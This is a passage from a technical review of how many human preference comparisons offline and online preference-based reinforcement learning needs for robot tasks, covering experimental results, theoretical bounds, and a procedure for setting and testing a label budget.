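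Most of the linear formula's advantage also disappeared. After 5,000 epochs with ranked lists, the exponential formula gave 75% and the linear one gave 81%. (The linear results for the two button tasks are identical, including the spread between runs, so one may be a copying error.) Ranked lists still beat separate pairs by 18 points, but they still had more than ten times as many updates. The paper does not report a test with equal numbers of updates, which would show how much of the advantage comes from ranking.

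Hejna and colleagues used a fixed set of 5,000 segments on each of six Meta-World tasks and raised the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to as many as 16. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), their method without a reward model, improved on every task except Plate Slide. Their baseline, P-IQL, which fits a reward model and then runs IQL, improved less and sometimes got worse.

They suspected underfitting, meaning that the reward model had not learned to reproduce the answers it was trained on. They had tuned every method for 10,000 comparisons, or two per segment, and kept the same settings as the data grew. On Door Open, the reward model's final training loss was near zero with two comparisons per segment and about 0.16 with 16 per segment. A loss of 0.16 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 85%.

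The number of times each comparison was repeated in training is consistent with this explanation. The reward model was trained for 50,000 steps on 96 comparisons per step, so with a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, each was used about 480 times. If 16 comparisons per segment means 80,000 in all, each would have been used only about 60 times.

The loss alone does not prove that underfitting hurt the policy. A network can memorise a small dataset, so a training loss near zero may be a sign of overfitting, and the loss often rises as a dataset grows even while predictions about new segments improve. A better test would be to train the reward model for longer on the larger dataset and see whether the policy recovers. Hejna and colleagues don't report this test, but Choi and colleagues' experiments with longer training come close. The ordinary reward model did better or about the same on all eight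 tasks in those experiments, which makes underfitting a plausible cause here too.

Hejna and colleagues think CPL gained from more comparisons because its loss, which directly contrasts the actions in preferred and rejected segments, benefits when each segment is compared with many others. CPL also has no reward model to underfit, but that does not fully explain the gain. The evidence is fairly limited because the Drawer Open curve in the main text comes from only two runs.

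### Beating the true reward

On the button-behind-a-wall task, LiRE succeeded 79% of the time with 500 comparisons and 81% with 1,000, while IQL trained on the true reward succeeded 56% of the time. Choi and colleagues suggest that rewards learned from preferences may be more effective for training than the true reward, as earlier papers had reported.

Their other results count against this as a general explanation. Policies trained with exponential-formula reward models, which learned from the same kind of labels, succeeded about 1% of the time or less on this task. Even after 5,000 epochs, ranked lists with the exponential formula reached only 37%. LiRE beat the true reward only with the linear formula, so the way that formula stretches high rewards is a more likely cause. How strongly IQL favors the actions it rates best depends on the size of the differences between rewards, so a stretched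 reward could produce a policy that favors those actions more strongly. Training IQL on a true reward stretched in the same way would test this. If that policy also reached about 80%, LiRE's advantage would have little to do with preferences.

The number of comparisons LiRE needs to beat the true-reward policy on this task is also uncertain. According to the paper, 100 are enough, but in one of its tables LiRE's success rate with 200 is 53%, slightly below that of the true-reward policy, and individual runs varied by about 24 points. With 500 or more, LiRE's lead is much clearer.

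### From 500 comparisons to 50

Taranovic and colleagues used far fewer preferences than most of these studies. For each of ten Meta-World tasks, they recorded behaviour from four policies that ranged from poor to nearly perfect. Their scripted teacher preferred segments whose actions were more probable under the best of the four policies, so its preferences roughly reflected regret instead of total reward. The segments were 64 steps long, and each result averages ten runs.

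PAWS (Preference Learning with Advantage-Weighted Segments) addresses a mismatch in the usual approach, where a comparison constrains only the sum of the scores in a segment but the policy learns from the score of each step. Suppose one model gives the two steps of a short segment advantages of 4 and −1, and another gives them 1 and 2. Both sum to 3, so comparisons of the whole segment cannot distinguish the models. But if a policy update weights each step by the exponential of its advantage, the first model would make the policy imitate the first step about 150 times as strongly as the second step. The other model would make it imitate the first step less strongly than the second.

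PAWS avoids this by giving every step in a segment the same weight:

1. Fit an advantage function A to the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula on its sum over each segment.
2. Give each segment τ the weight w(τ) = exp(A(τ)/λ), where A(τ) is that sum.
3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, multiplying each action's contribution by the weight of its segment.

The policy therefore maximises

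Σ w(τ) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the first sum runs over segments and the second over the steps in each one. This is behaviour cloning that pays more attention to better segments.

The constant λ controls how selective the imitation is. PAWS sets it through the effective sample size, n = (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a segment's weight. This estimates how many segments contribute substantially. For four segments with summed advantages of 2, 0, 0 and 0, λ = 1 gives weights of 7.4, 1, 1 and 1, and n is about 1.9. Raising λ to 2 lowers the first weight to 2.7 and raises n to about 3.1. Taranovic and colleagues set n to 10% of the segments in the Meta-World experiments.

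| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons | Difference from behaviour cloning at 50 | Difference at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% | – | – |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 45.7% | 59.8% | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% | −3.3 | +10.3 |
| CPL, held close to the cloned policy | 42.1% | 67.3% | −4.1 | +10.0 |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% | +2.7 | +13.4 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% | +3.9 | +16.2 |
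| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% | +4.6 | +21.0 |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% | +5.4 | +20.9 |

PAWS is clearly ahead with 500 comparisons. With 50, it leads Preference Transformer by at most 1.5 points, which is less than the uncertainty implied by the variation between runs, and no method beats cloning by more than about five points.

To test the segment-level update, the researchers kept the same kind of advantage function but trained the policy on single steps instead of segments. With 50 comparisons, success fell from 51% to 40% for the simple network and from 52% to 44% for the transformer. With 500 comparisons, it fell from 78% to 67% for the simple network and from 78% to 63% for the transformer. In another test, they trained the advantage function on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments and shortened only the segments used in the policy update. Success fell steadily,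 from 78% with 64-step segments to 64% with eight-step segments.

These tests are good evidence that the segment-level update helps on these recordings, but they do not support the paper's claim that the benefit is especially large when data are scarce. For the simple network, the gap was 11 points at both dataset sizes, and for the transformer it was larger with 500 comparisons.

The recordings also suit the method. Each segment comes from a single policy, so its actions tend to be of similar quality and one weight fits them all reasonably well. Hejna and colleagues added random noise to individual actions, which mixes good and bad steps within a segment. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that a separate weight for each step would probably work better on such data.

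The same test on four simulated walking and running robots gave less consistent results. The paper says that both versions of PAWS beat every baseline at both sizes, but its table has exceptions. With 50 comparisons on HalfCheetah, PAWS with the simple network earned an average return of 810, while behaviour cloning earned 1,019. The number of comparisons made a very large difference on Walker2d, where P-IQL rose from 116 to 947 and PAWS with the simple network from 235 to 1,023. Cloning rose only from 167 to 266, so most of the improvement on that task must come from the labels.

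### Falling below behaviour cloning

With 50 comparisons, both versions of CPL did worse on average than cloning the same segments. Standard CPL trailed cloning by 3.3 points, only slightly more than run-to-run variation would explain. More than a third of that gap comes from Door Open, where CPL succeeded 36% of the time and cloning 48%. Inverse Preference Learning trailed cloning by half a point, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

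The same problem appeared with human labels on Door Open. Ten people not involved in the research each answered 50 comparisons, and each person's answers were used for one training run. CPL reached 56% and P-IQL 64%, both worse than behaviour cloning, which uses no labels and reached 74%. Preference Transformer and Inverse Preference Learning did slightly better than cloning, at 77% and 76%, and the two versions of PAWS reached 82% and 86%. Cloning did much better than in the scripted experiment, so the recordings must have been different, and scores from the two experiments are not comparable. On Button Press, every method beat cloning.

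Taranovic and colleagues suggest that methods without a reward model, such as CPL, perform poorly with limited preference data because they do not capture complex dependencies between states and actions. Their main explanation, the mismatch between segments and steps, cannot account for CPL's result because CPL also trains its policy on sums over whole segments.

The mathematics of CPL suggests another reason. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a state with three actions in which the data compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. Policies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 or 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 both fit these comparisons perfectly, although the second usually takes the action that was never compared. Behaviour cloning would not choose the second policy because it directly trains the policy to make recorded actions more likely. CPL's extra weight on preferred segments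 discourages such policies, but its loss still lowers the probability of actions in rejected segments. Those actions may have been competent if the segment was only slightly worse than the preferred one, and a dataset of 50 comparisons may have too few others to correct the mistake. This is conjecture, and testing it would mean measuring how much probability CPL moves away from recorded actions as the dataset shrinks.

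Settings may matter just as much. Taranovic and colleagues ran the baselines with the settings that Hejna and colleagues recommended, which were tuned on 10,000 comparisons, 200 times as many as in the smaller dataset here. PAWS can stop training its advantage function early, so it partly adapts to the size of the dataset.

PAWS's results depend heavily on its settings. With 50 comparisons, both versions fell below cloning on Drawer Open, Lever Pull and Peg Insert Side. In a separate test on Drawer Open, Peg Insert Side and Sweep Into, an effective sample size of 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but a much larger one worked better with 50. If 50 comparisons supply 100 segments, then at 10% the policy learns mainly from about ten of them. A larger effective sample size might let PAWS match cloning on at least some of the tasks where it fell short.

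### Which results carry over

More comparisons improved the average result in almost every experiment, but changes to the training procedure often mattered as much as large changes in the number of labels. These included changes to the score formula and training time in Choi and colleagues' experiments, the segment-level update in Taranovic and colleagues' experiments, and the choice of reward network in the online robot-arm experiments. A label budget reported in one paper therefore depends on its training settings as well as its task.

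Choi and colleagues and Taranovic and colleagues both trained a reward-like model on 500 scripted comparisons and then ran IQL, but they found very different gaps in success rate between the same two tasks. Choi and colleagues reported 98% on Drawer Open and 25% on Sweep Into, a gap of 73 points. Taranovic and colleagues reported 71% and 66%, a gap of five points. The two papers used different teachers, segment lengths, recordings and scoring methods. Choi and colleagues averaged the last five policies of each run, while Taranovic and colleagues reported the peak of a smoothed curve. Reporting the peak favours higher numbers, so it cannot explain why Drawer Open scored lower in the second paper.

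The ranking of methods also changed. CPL beat P-IQL on most of Hejna and colleagues' tasks with 10,000 comparisons, but P-IQL had the higher average in Taranovic and colleagues' experiments with 500 or 50. The number of comparisons or the way Taranovic and colleagues made their recordings could explain the difference. Preference Transformer was the best baseline in the 2026 experiments but no better than an ordinary reward model in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

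DPPO did poorly in tests by Taranovic and colleagues, averaging 13% with 50 comparisons and 14% with 500. They attribute this to the lack of the large unlabelled dataset that DPPO relies on, and note that Hindsight Preference Learning, a 2024 method, also needs large amounts of unlabelled data. The lack of unlabelled data is probably not the whole explanation, since DPPO averaged only 15% with 500 comparisons in tests by Choi and colleagues, who had a large pool of unlabelled recordings.

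LiRE's advantage also depends on the recordings. Choi and colleagues built a second collection of recordings from expert, noisy and random policies. On Box Close, LiRE reached 89% with 1,000 comparisons on the original recordings but only 28% on the new ones, where DPPO reached 43%. On Hammer, LiRE was far ahead of the other methods with 500 comparisons, at 50%. With 1,000 it fell to 42%, but the spread between runs almost doubled, so the drop may be noise.

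## What theory says about the number of comparisons

Mathematical results give either a lower bound, which is a number of comparisons that every method needs, or an upper bound, which is a number that is enough for a particular method if certain assumptions hold. For robot tasks, the gap between the two is too wide for them to replace an experiment, but they help explain why some comparisons are worth much more than others.

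### Counting bits

Suppose the judge's reward function is on a list of one million, and the judge never makes a mistake. Each comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit of information, enough to rule out half of the remaining functions. Nineteen answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁹ = 524,288 functions and 20 can distinguish up to 1,048,576, so any learning algorithm needs at least 20 comparisons to identify the judge's function.

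Mistakes raise this number. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, it carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge picks the worse of two segments 26.9% of the time when their summed rewards differ by 1. At that error rate an answer carries about 0.16 bits, and the bound rises to about 125 comparisons. At an error rate of 10%, an answer carries 0.53 bits and the bound is 38, or 1.9 times the bound for a perfect judge. In the PEBBLE re-runs, the same error rate roughly doubled the number of comparisons needed on Walker but quadrupled it on Quadruped, so on Quadruped the method seems to have lost more to the errors than information theory requires.

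The bound assumes that every comparison splits the remaining candidate rewards in half. In practice the pairs come from whatever the agent has recorded, and if nearly all the candidates rank a pair the same way, the answer rules out very few of them.

The count can also be too high, because an agent needs a good policy, not the exact reward. If the million functions lead to only 1,000 different best policies, ten perfect answers could be enough. On the other hand, different rewards can give the same answers to every comparison. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that more than one reward generally explains the same feedback. For example, comparisons between segments of equal length leave the reward's zero point unknown, and the zero point can change which policy is best in a task where episodes may end early.

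### A reward with d features

A neural network's weights vary continuously, so it can represent infinitely many rewards. The simplest case that theory can handle is a linear reward, a weighted sum of d known features such as forward speed, torso height and energy use. The learner must estimate the judge's weights, a vector θ, from the comparisons. For each pair of segments, let x be the first segment's summed features minus the second's. The judge then prefers the first segment with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−θ·x)).

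The estimation error follows in four steps:

1. One comparison adds P(1 − P)xxᵀ to the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the answers peaks around the best-fitting weights.
2. After n comparisons, the total is about nwΣ, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ and w is a typical value of P(1 − P).
3. When n is large, the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights is about the inverse of this total, (nwΣ)⁻¹.
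4. The mean squared error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over pairs like those compared, is the trace of Σ(nwΣ)⁻¹, which equals d/(nw).

The typical error is therefore about √(d/(nw)). With ten features and w = 0.2, it is 0.32 after 500 comparisons and 0.16 after 2,000. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same error. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a version of this for finite n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

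The next table applies the formula to a single feature whose true weight is 1. It shows how many comparisons bring the standard error of the estimated weight down to 0.1.

| Difference between the segments | Chance that the judge picks the better one | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

When two segments are nearly identical, the judge's answer is close to a coin toss. When they are very different, the judge almost always gives the expected answer, which confirms that the feature is good but gives little information about how good. The most informative difference is about 2.4. If a policy depends only on whether moving forward is good or bad, comparisons with large differences can establish that much faster than the last row suggests.

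A noisier judge increases the number of comparisons needed, just as smaller differences do. Doubling the scale of the judge's noise is equivalent to halving every difference, so it would raise the number needed at a difference of 1 from 510 to 1,700.

These formulas rely on shared features to link one comparison to another. Without features, each segment needs its own score, and the choice of which pairs to compare matters much more. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) derived tight error bounds for this case in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. The bounds depend on the graph in which a line joins every two items that have been compared. If 500 comparisons cover 1,000 different segments, the graph consists of 500 disconnected pairs, and the comparisons alone can't rank a segment in one pair against a segment in another. A reward model can do so only because of the assumption that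 similar states deserve similar scores.

The Bradley-Terry formula also makes it possible to infer how two items compare when they were never compared directly. According to *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017), a connected graph is enough for models of this kind to recover the right answer given unlimited data, but under weaker assumptions many connected graphs are not enough. Suppose a judge picks the better item 80% of the time, however much better it is. If A and B are both better than C, each beats C in 80% of comparisons, and no number of comparisons with C will show whether A or B is better. Comparisons by a perfect scripted teacher have the same limitation.

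### What the comparisons have to cover

The error in step 4 is an average over pairs like those in the data. If a feature never differs within a compared pair, its estimated weight could be anything. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case in which a policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the data contain. In the same case, the loss of a pessimistic policy, which lowers the estimated reward of actions that the data cover poorly, shrinks at the usual √(d/n) rate.

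*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends this guarantee to rewards that need not be linear. Its method finds the reward function that best fits the answers and keeps every function that fits almost as well. For each policy, it finds the smallest advantage over a reference behaviour under any of these functions, then chooses the policy for which that advantage is largest. It needs the reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

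If the set of allowed functions contains the true reward, rewards are bounded and the method knows how the environment responds to actions, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √( c C² κ² log(𝒩/δ) / N )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J(π) | The average total of true reward that a policy π collects in one attempt |
| π* | The target, which can be the best policy or any other |
| π̂ | The policy that the method returns |
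| N | The number of comparisons, each between two whole attempts |
| δ | The accepted chance that the guarantee fails |
| 𝒩 | Roughly, the number of different patterns of preference that the allowed reward functions can produce, at a resolution of 1/N |
| κ | One divided by the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities |
| C | The coverage coefficient, where smaller is better |
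| c | A fixed constant whose value the theorem does not give |

For a linear reward with d features, log 𝒩 grows roughly in proportion to d, which gives the √(d/N) rate again.

Each allowed reward function gives a ratio, which is how much it underrates the target policy relative to the reference behaviour, divided by its root-mean-square error on pairs like those compared. C is the largest of these ratios, or zero if they are all negative. If one function has an error of 0.1 on such pairs but underrates the target by 5, C is at least 50. Since N grows with C², the guarantee then requires at least 2,500 times as many comparisons as it would if C were 1. If some function has zero error on such pairs and still underrates the target, C is infinite and there is no guarantee, however large N is.

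The coverage condition requires C to be finite, so the data have to cover the target policy but not every bad policy. The usual method, which trains on a single reward model, has no protection against bad policies that the data don't cover. A pessimistic method would have rejected the Reacher's spinning, for example, if it had kept another reward function that fitted the answers equally well and gave spinning a low score.

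A two-step task shows why more comparisons of the wrong behaviours may not help. A robot lifts a cup and puts it down, and can do each part quickly or carefully. In every recording it does one part quickly and the other carefully, and the judge is indifferent between the two kinds of recording. The judge may prefer speed in both parts or care in both parts, since either preference would make the recordings equally good. More comparisons of these recordings would not show which preference the judge has, but a few that include a recording with both parts done quickly would.

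Each correct choice appears in half of the recordings, so the individual steps are well covered, but no recording combines all the correct choices. Zhan and colleagues prove that when only the individual steps meet a coverage condition, the error need not shrink at all as N grows. Coverage of whole attempts can also be exponentially worse than coverage of steps. For example, if each of ten correct choices appears independently half the time, all ten appear together in one of 1,024 attempts on average.

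Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain a guarantee that requires coverage of only individual steps. Their result probably differs because they assume that all the recordings came from a single policy that chose each action from the current state alone. Such a policy would sometimes do both parts of the cup task quickly. Offline datasets often mix recordings from many policies, in which case the assumption may fail.

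Ren and Xie also show that when each attempt of H steps has one numerical score, reaching an error of ε can take on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts. Their upper bound for comparisons grows with H in the same way. Doubling the length then multiplies the number by 16, or by four if the acceptable error doubles along with the maximum reward. When every step must succeed, they prove that learning from success-or-failure labels can take far more attempts, on the order of 2ᴴ. With two choices at each of 20 steps, for example, about one random attempt in a million succeeds, and every failure gets the same label however many steps were right.

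### Choosing informative comparisons

An online method can go and find the behaviour that its data lack, at a cost. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that repeatedly draws random reward weights, spread most widely where its estimate is least certain, and trains a policy to maximise the resulting reward. A judge compares one attempt by this policy with one by the previous policy. The number of comparisons sufficient to find a policy within ε of the best is

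Õ(κd³/ε²)

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The bound assumes linear rewards, known features, Bradley-Terry answers and a reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably finds a near-optimal policy for any reward. Halving ε quadruples the number, as before, but doubling the number of features multiplies it by eight. Part of that increase is the price of random exploration. A competing method has a bound with d² in place of d³, but it also depends on the number of states and requires an optimisation that is computationally intractable.

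Many of the comparisons collected this way would be redundant, so a second version of the algorithm uses optimal experimental design to choose among them. It keeps a matrix V, the sum of xxᵀ over the comparisons so far plus a small starting value. A larger determinant of V means a smaller region of plausible weights. A new comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x, so the algorithm picks the pair with the largest xᵀV⁻¹x, updates V and repeats.

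For example, suppose there are two features, V starts as the identity matrix, and three pairs have feature differences of (1, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.8). Their values of xᵀV⁻¹x are 1, 0.81 and 0.64, so the software chooses the first pair. After that comparison, the first two values fall to 0.5 and 0.41 while the third stays at 0.64, so the third pair, initially the least useful, is now the most useful. The calculation doesn't depend on the judge's answers, so the software can choose a whole batch in advance and several people can label it at once. The software stops choosing pairs when the determinant of V reaches the value it would have if every pair were labelled once.

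Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm on Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, over ten runs with a scripted teacher. With at most 150 comparisons, all versions of the algorithm did about as well as PPO trained on the true reward, and the version with experimental design needed the fewest comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment covers only one simple task. Sekhari and colleagues showed in 2023 that choosing comparisons carefully cannot greatly reduce the number needed in the worst case. With neural networks, the features also change during training, which makes selection less dependable in practice.

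### A scaling law from language models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support, whatever the learning method. Their answer is that the gain over a starting policy grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the new policy may move from the starting one. (K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.)

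The law comes from a simple model in which each response has an independent reward drawn from the same normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. The best of m independent draws averages about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, so even if the policy always picks the best compared response, its gain grows only as the square root of log M. By this approximation, going from 100 comparisons to 4,000 raises the maximum gain by about a third.

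To test this law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and the large model scored its choices. For the smallest model, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, a fit statistically indistinguishable from that of the proposed law. For the other two small models, √(log M) fit better than log M, but by small margins.

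In the noise test, the large model's answers followed Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The proposed curve still explained 95 to 96% of the variation in peak gain for the two models tested, although log M fitted slightly better for the smaller one. The 95 to 96% figures describe the shape of the curve, so they do not show how much the noise reduced the reward.

Every prompt in the experiment contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts. Each model trained for one pass in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Some of the growth could therefore come from longer training, as in the offline robot experiments. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences, actual policy training and adaptively chosen comparisons as open questions.

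They tested no control tasks, and their model does not fit control well. It treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about behaviour outside the pair. But a robot's reward model works by applying what it learned from one segment to others. A policy can also combine good steps from several segments into behaviour better than any one of those segments.

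PEBBLE's scores allow a rough check. On Walker, a √(log M) curve drawn through the scores for 50 and 1,000 comparisons predicts scores of 0.58 with 250 comparisons and 0.72 with 500, close to the measured 0.59 and 0.74. But a log M curve does nearly as well, and the two curves differ by far less than individual runs did. On Sweep Into, the law fails over the range tested. It predicts that each doubling of the number of comparisons raises the score slightly less than the doubling before, but each raised it more. There is no good reason yet to use the law for robot tasks.

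### Why the bounds do not give a label budget

Zhan and colleagues' guarantee is loose. If c and C are both 1, log(𝒩/δ) is 50, and the acceptable error is a tenth of the maximum total reward, the formula gives about 130,000 comparisons when that maximum is 1, 4.5 million when it is 5, and 24 billion when it is 10. The increase comes from κ, which is calculated as if every pair's rewards were as far apart as possible. A judge becomes more reliable as the gap grows, and many pairs have moderate gaps. A task that needs 100 comparisons and one that needs 4,000 both fall far below these figures, and both can lie above the information bound.

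The number of features is not available either, because a neural network learns its own features. Its number of parameters is a poor substitute, since many combinations of parameters produce nearly the same reward. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) avoids fixed features by assuming only that rewards and the environment's responses vary smoothly, but its guarantee can be very weak. In one case it covers, halving the average shortfall takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons, compared with four times for a linear reward.

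The bounds also assume that the software finds the best-fitting reward and a near-optimal policy for it. They don't account for training time, which mattered more than doubling the number of comparisons in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

Coverage is probably the hardest quantity to estimate, because calculating C requires the true reward, which the comparisons are used to learn. The guarantee depends on C², so if two tasks were identical except that C was 6.3 times as large in the second, the first could need 100 comparisons and the second 4,000.

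## Setting a label budget and testing whether it is enough

No theoretical bound or published label count gives a reliable budget for a new task, so the budget has to come from an experiment on that task or a similar one. The basic experiment is to train the same system on increasing numbers of comparisons and check the results against policies that used none. This takes dozens of training runs but little human time, because a scripted teacher can answer most of the comparisons.

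### Choosing the measure of success

A budget can be enough by one measure and too small by another. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained a simulated racing car on 500 human comparisons. In one version, the judge picked the better clip or declared a tie. In another, the judge also gave a reason, and the training label was stronger when the reason was that a car had left the road (1) than when it was anything else (0.75). The car trained without reasons earned higher returns, but the car trained with reasons spent less time on the grass. Someone who chose the measure after seeing these results could call either version better.

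The pass mark should include a minimum return as well as a minimum normalised return, because a policy can match the true-reward policy when both are poor. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained policies on recordings of a Half-Cheetah moving at random. They used the true reward with two offline algorithms. Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to high reward, produced an average return of 11. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) produced 3,141 from the same recordings. A preference-trained policy with a return of 11 would therefore get a perfect normalised score if it were compared with AWR's policy.

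If the task has no true reward, people can rate videos of the trained policies against written criteria, without knowing how many comparisons each policy used. For a task that requires movement, the criteria should include a minimum distance, because a stalled policy can otherwise score fairly well.

### The size sweep

A sweep for offline training has seven steps:

1. Write down the measure, the pass mark for a single run, the numbers of comparisons to test, the number of runs and the stopping rule.
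2. If the task or a similar one has a true reward, have a scripted teacher answer 800 comparisons.
3. Shuffle them and train on the first 50, then the first 100, 200, 400 and all 800.
4. Repeat this with at least ten random seeds, which set the starting weights of the networks and the order of the data. Reshuffle the comparisons each time.
5. Train the control policies described below on the same recordings.
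6. Pick the smallest number of comparisons that satisfies the rule, and test it again with new seeds and new comparisons.
7. Collect human comparisons in stages of the same sizes, and stop by the same rule.

The subsets in step 3 are nested, so the set of 100 comparisons includes the first 50. Within a seed, any change in the result comes from adding comparisons or from randomness in training, not from swapping one set of comparisons for another. Nesting also saves labels, since five separate sets would need 1,550 comparisons instead of 800. Doubling the size each time covers a wide range with few tests, and further runs can narrow down the interval where the policy starts to pass.

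Nested subsets make results at the larger sizes look more reliable than they are. Seeds share few comparisons at 50 but all of them at 800, so the spread across seeds at 800 omits the variation due to which pairs the judge saw. A scripted teacher can label a separate set of 800 for each seed. This is usually too expensive with people, so step 6 requires new comparisons only at the chosen size.

Online training needs a separate run for each label budget, because the agent's behaviour determines which segments the judge sees. A scripted teacher can label all of these runs. People can then label a few runs at the chosen budget, and at half that budget if they have time.

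The stopping rule has to come first because several sizes give several chances to be lucky. Suppose that 70% of runs pass at every size, and the rule accepts any size at which nine out of ten pass. One size would satisfy the rule by luck 15% of the time, but at least one of five would do so 55% of the time. If the rule also requires the next larger size to pass, the chance of a false success falls below 9%. (These figures treat the sizes as independent, which nested subsets are not, so they are only a guide.)

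### A good average with failed runs

The scores below are invented. Each is a fraction of the true-reward policy's return, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.8. The interquartile mean is the average score after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the runs.

| Comparisons | Invented scores of ten runs, in order | Mean | Interquartile mean | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.44, 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0 |
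| 100 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.14, 0.38, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.84, 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 8 |
| 400 | 0.78, 0.85, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.86, 0.89, 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.97, 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 10 |

With 200 comparisons, the mean reaches the pass mark and the interquartile mean is almost perfect, but two of the ten policies are useless. From 200 to 400 comparisons, the interquartile mean falls while the worst run improves from 0.06 to 0.78. Under the rule above, the budget is 400, because nine runs pass at 400 and all ten pass at 800.

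The interquartile mean, which Lee and colleagues use in B-Pref, suits comparisons between algorithms because one unusual run can't decide the result. Failures matter most when setting a budget, though, so a report should list every run or at least count the failures. The choice of average can make a large difference. In one of Shin and colleagues' experiments with three runs, randomly chosen comparisons scored 111 by the mean and 64 by the interquartile mean, on a scale where the true-reward policy scored 100. One very good run probably accounts for most of the gap.

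Ten runs still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If nine pass, the true rate could be as high as 39% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and if all ten pass, it could be as high as 26%. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% at the same confidence level takes 29 runs without a failure.

Two hundred comparisons could still be the better choice for someone who can recognise a failed policy with little effort. If each run fails independently 20% of the time, three runs will produce at least one good policy 99% of the time, and the extra runs use more computing but no more labels. This works only if the failures come from randomness in training, because every run on an unlucky set of comparisons may fail. Retraining on the failed sets with new starting weights would show whether the training or the comparisons are the cause.

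### Four controls

A high score shows that comparisons helped only if the same system would have scored lower without them. Four controls check this.

| Control | How to run it | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Imitate the recordings without a reward | Copying the recordings is enough |
| Constant reward | Give every step the same reward and run the usual offline algorithm | The algorithm does well without any information about the task |
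| Random reward | Fit the usual reward model to coin-flip answers about the same pairs | An arbitrary reward works too |
| True reward | Run the usual algorithm on the benchmark's reward | The recordings and the algorithm are good enough for the task |

A low score on the last control means that the recordings or the algorithm limit the result, so more comparisons may not help. Drawing an independent random number for each step is a simpler way to make a random reward, but fitting the reward model to coin-flip labels gives a reward about as smooth as the learned one. Coin-flip labels also work for methods without a reward model, such as contrastive preference learning.

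For AWR, the first two controls are the same if the constant reward is zero. AWR weights each recorded action by exp((R − V)/β), where R is the total reward that followed the action, V is the average total reward from that state and β is a fixed parameter. When every reward is zero, R and V are also zero, so every weight is e⁰ = 1 and AWR becomes behaviour cloning.

Other constants can give the policy information when some episodes end early. Suppose the reward is 1 per step, and from the same state one recording continues for 50 steps and another for 100. V is 75, so with β = 25 the weights are e⁻¹ = 0.37 and e¹ = 2.7, and the policy imitates the longer recording about seven times as strongly. A reward of −1 per step swaps the weights. If episodes end when a robot falls over, the robot therefore learns to stay up when the constant is positive and to fall when it is negative.

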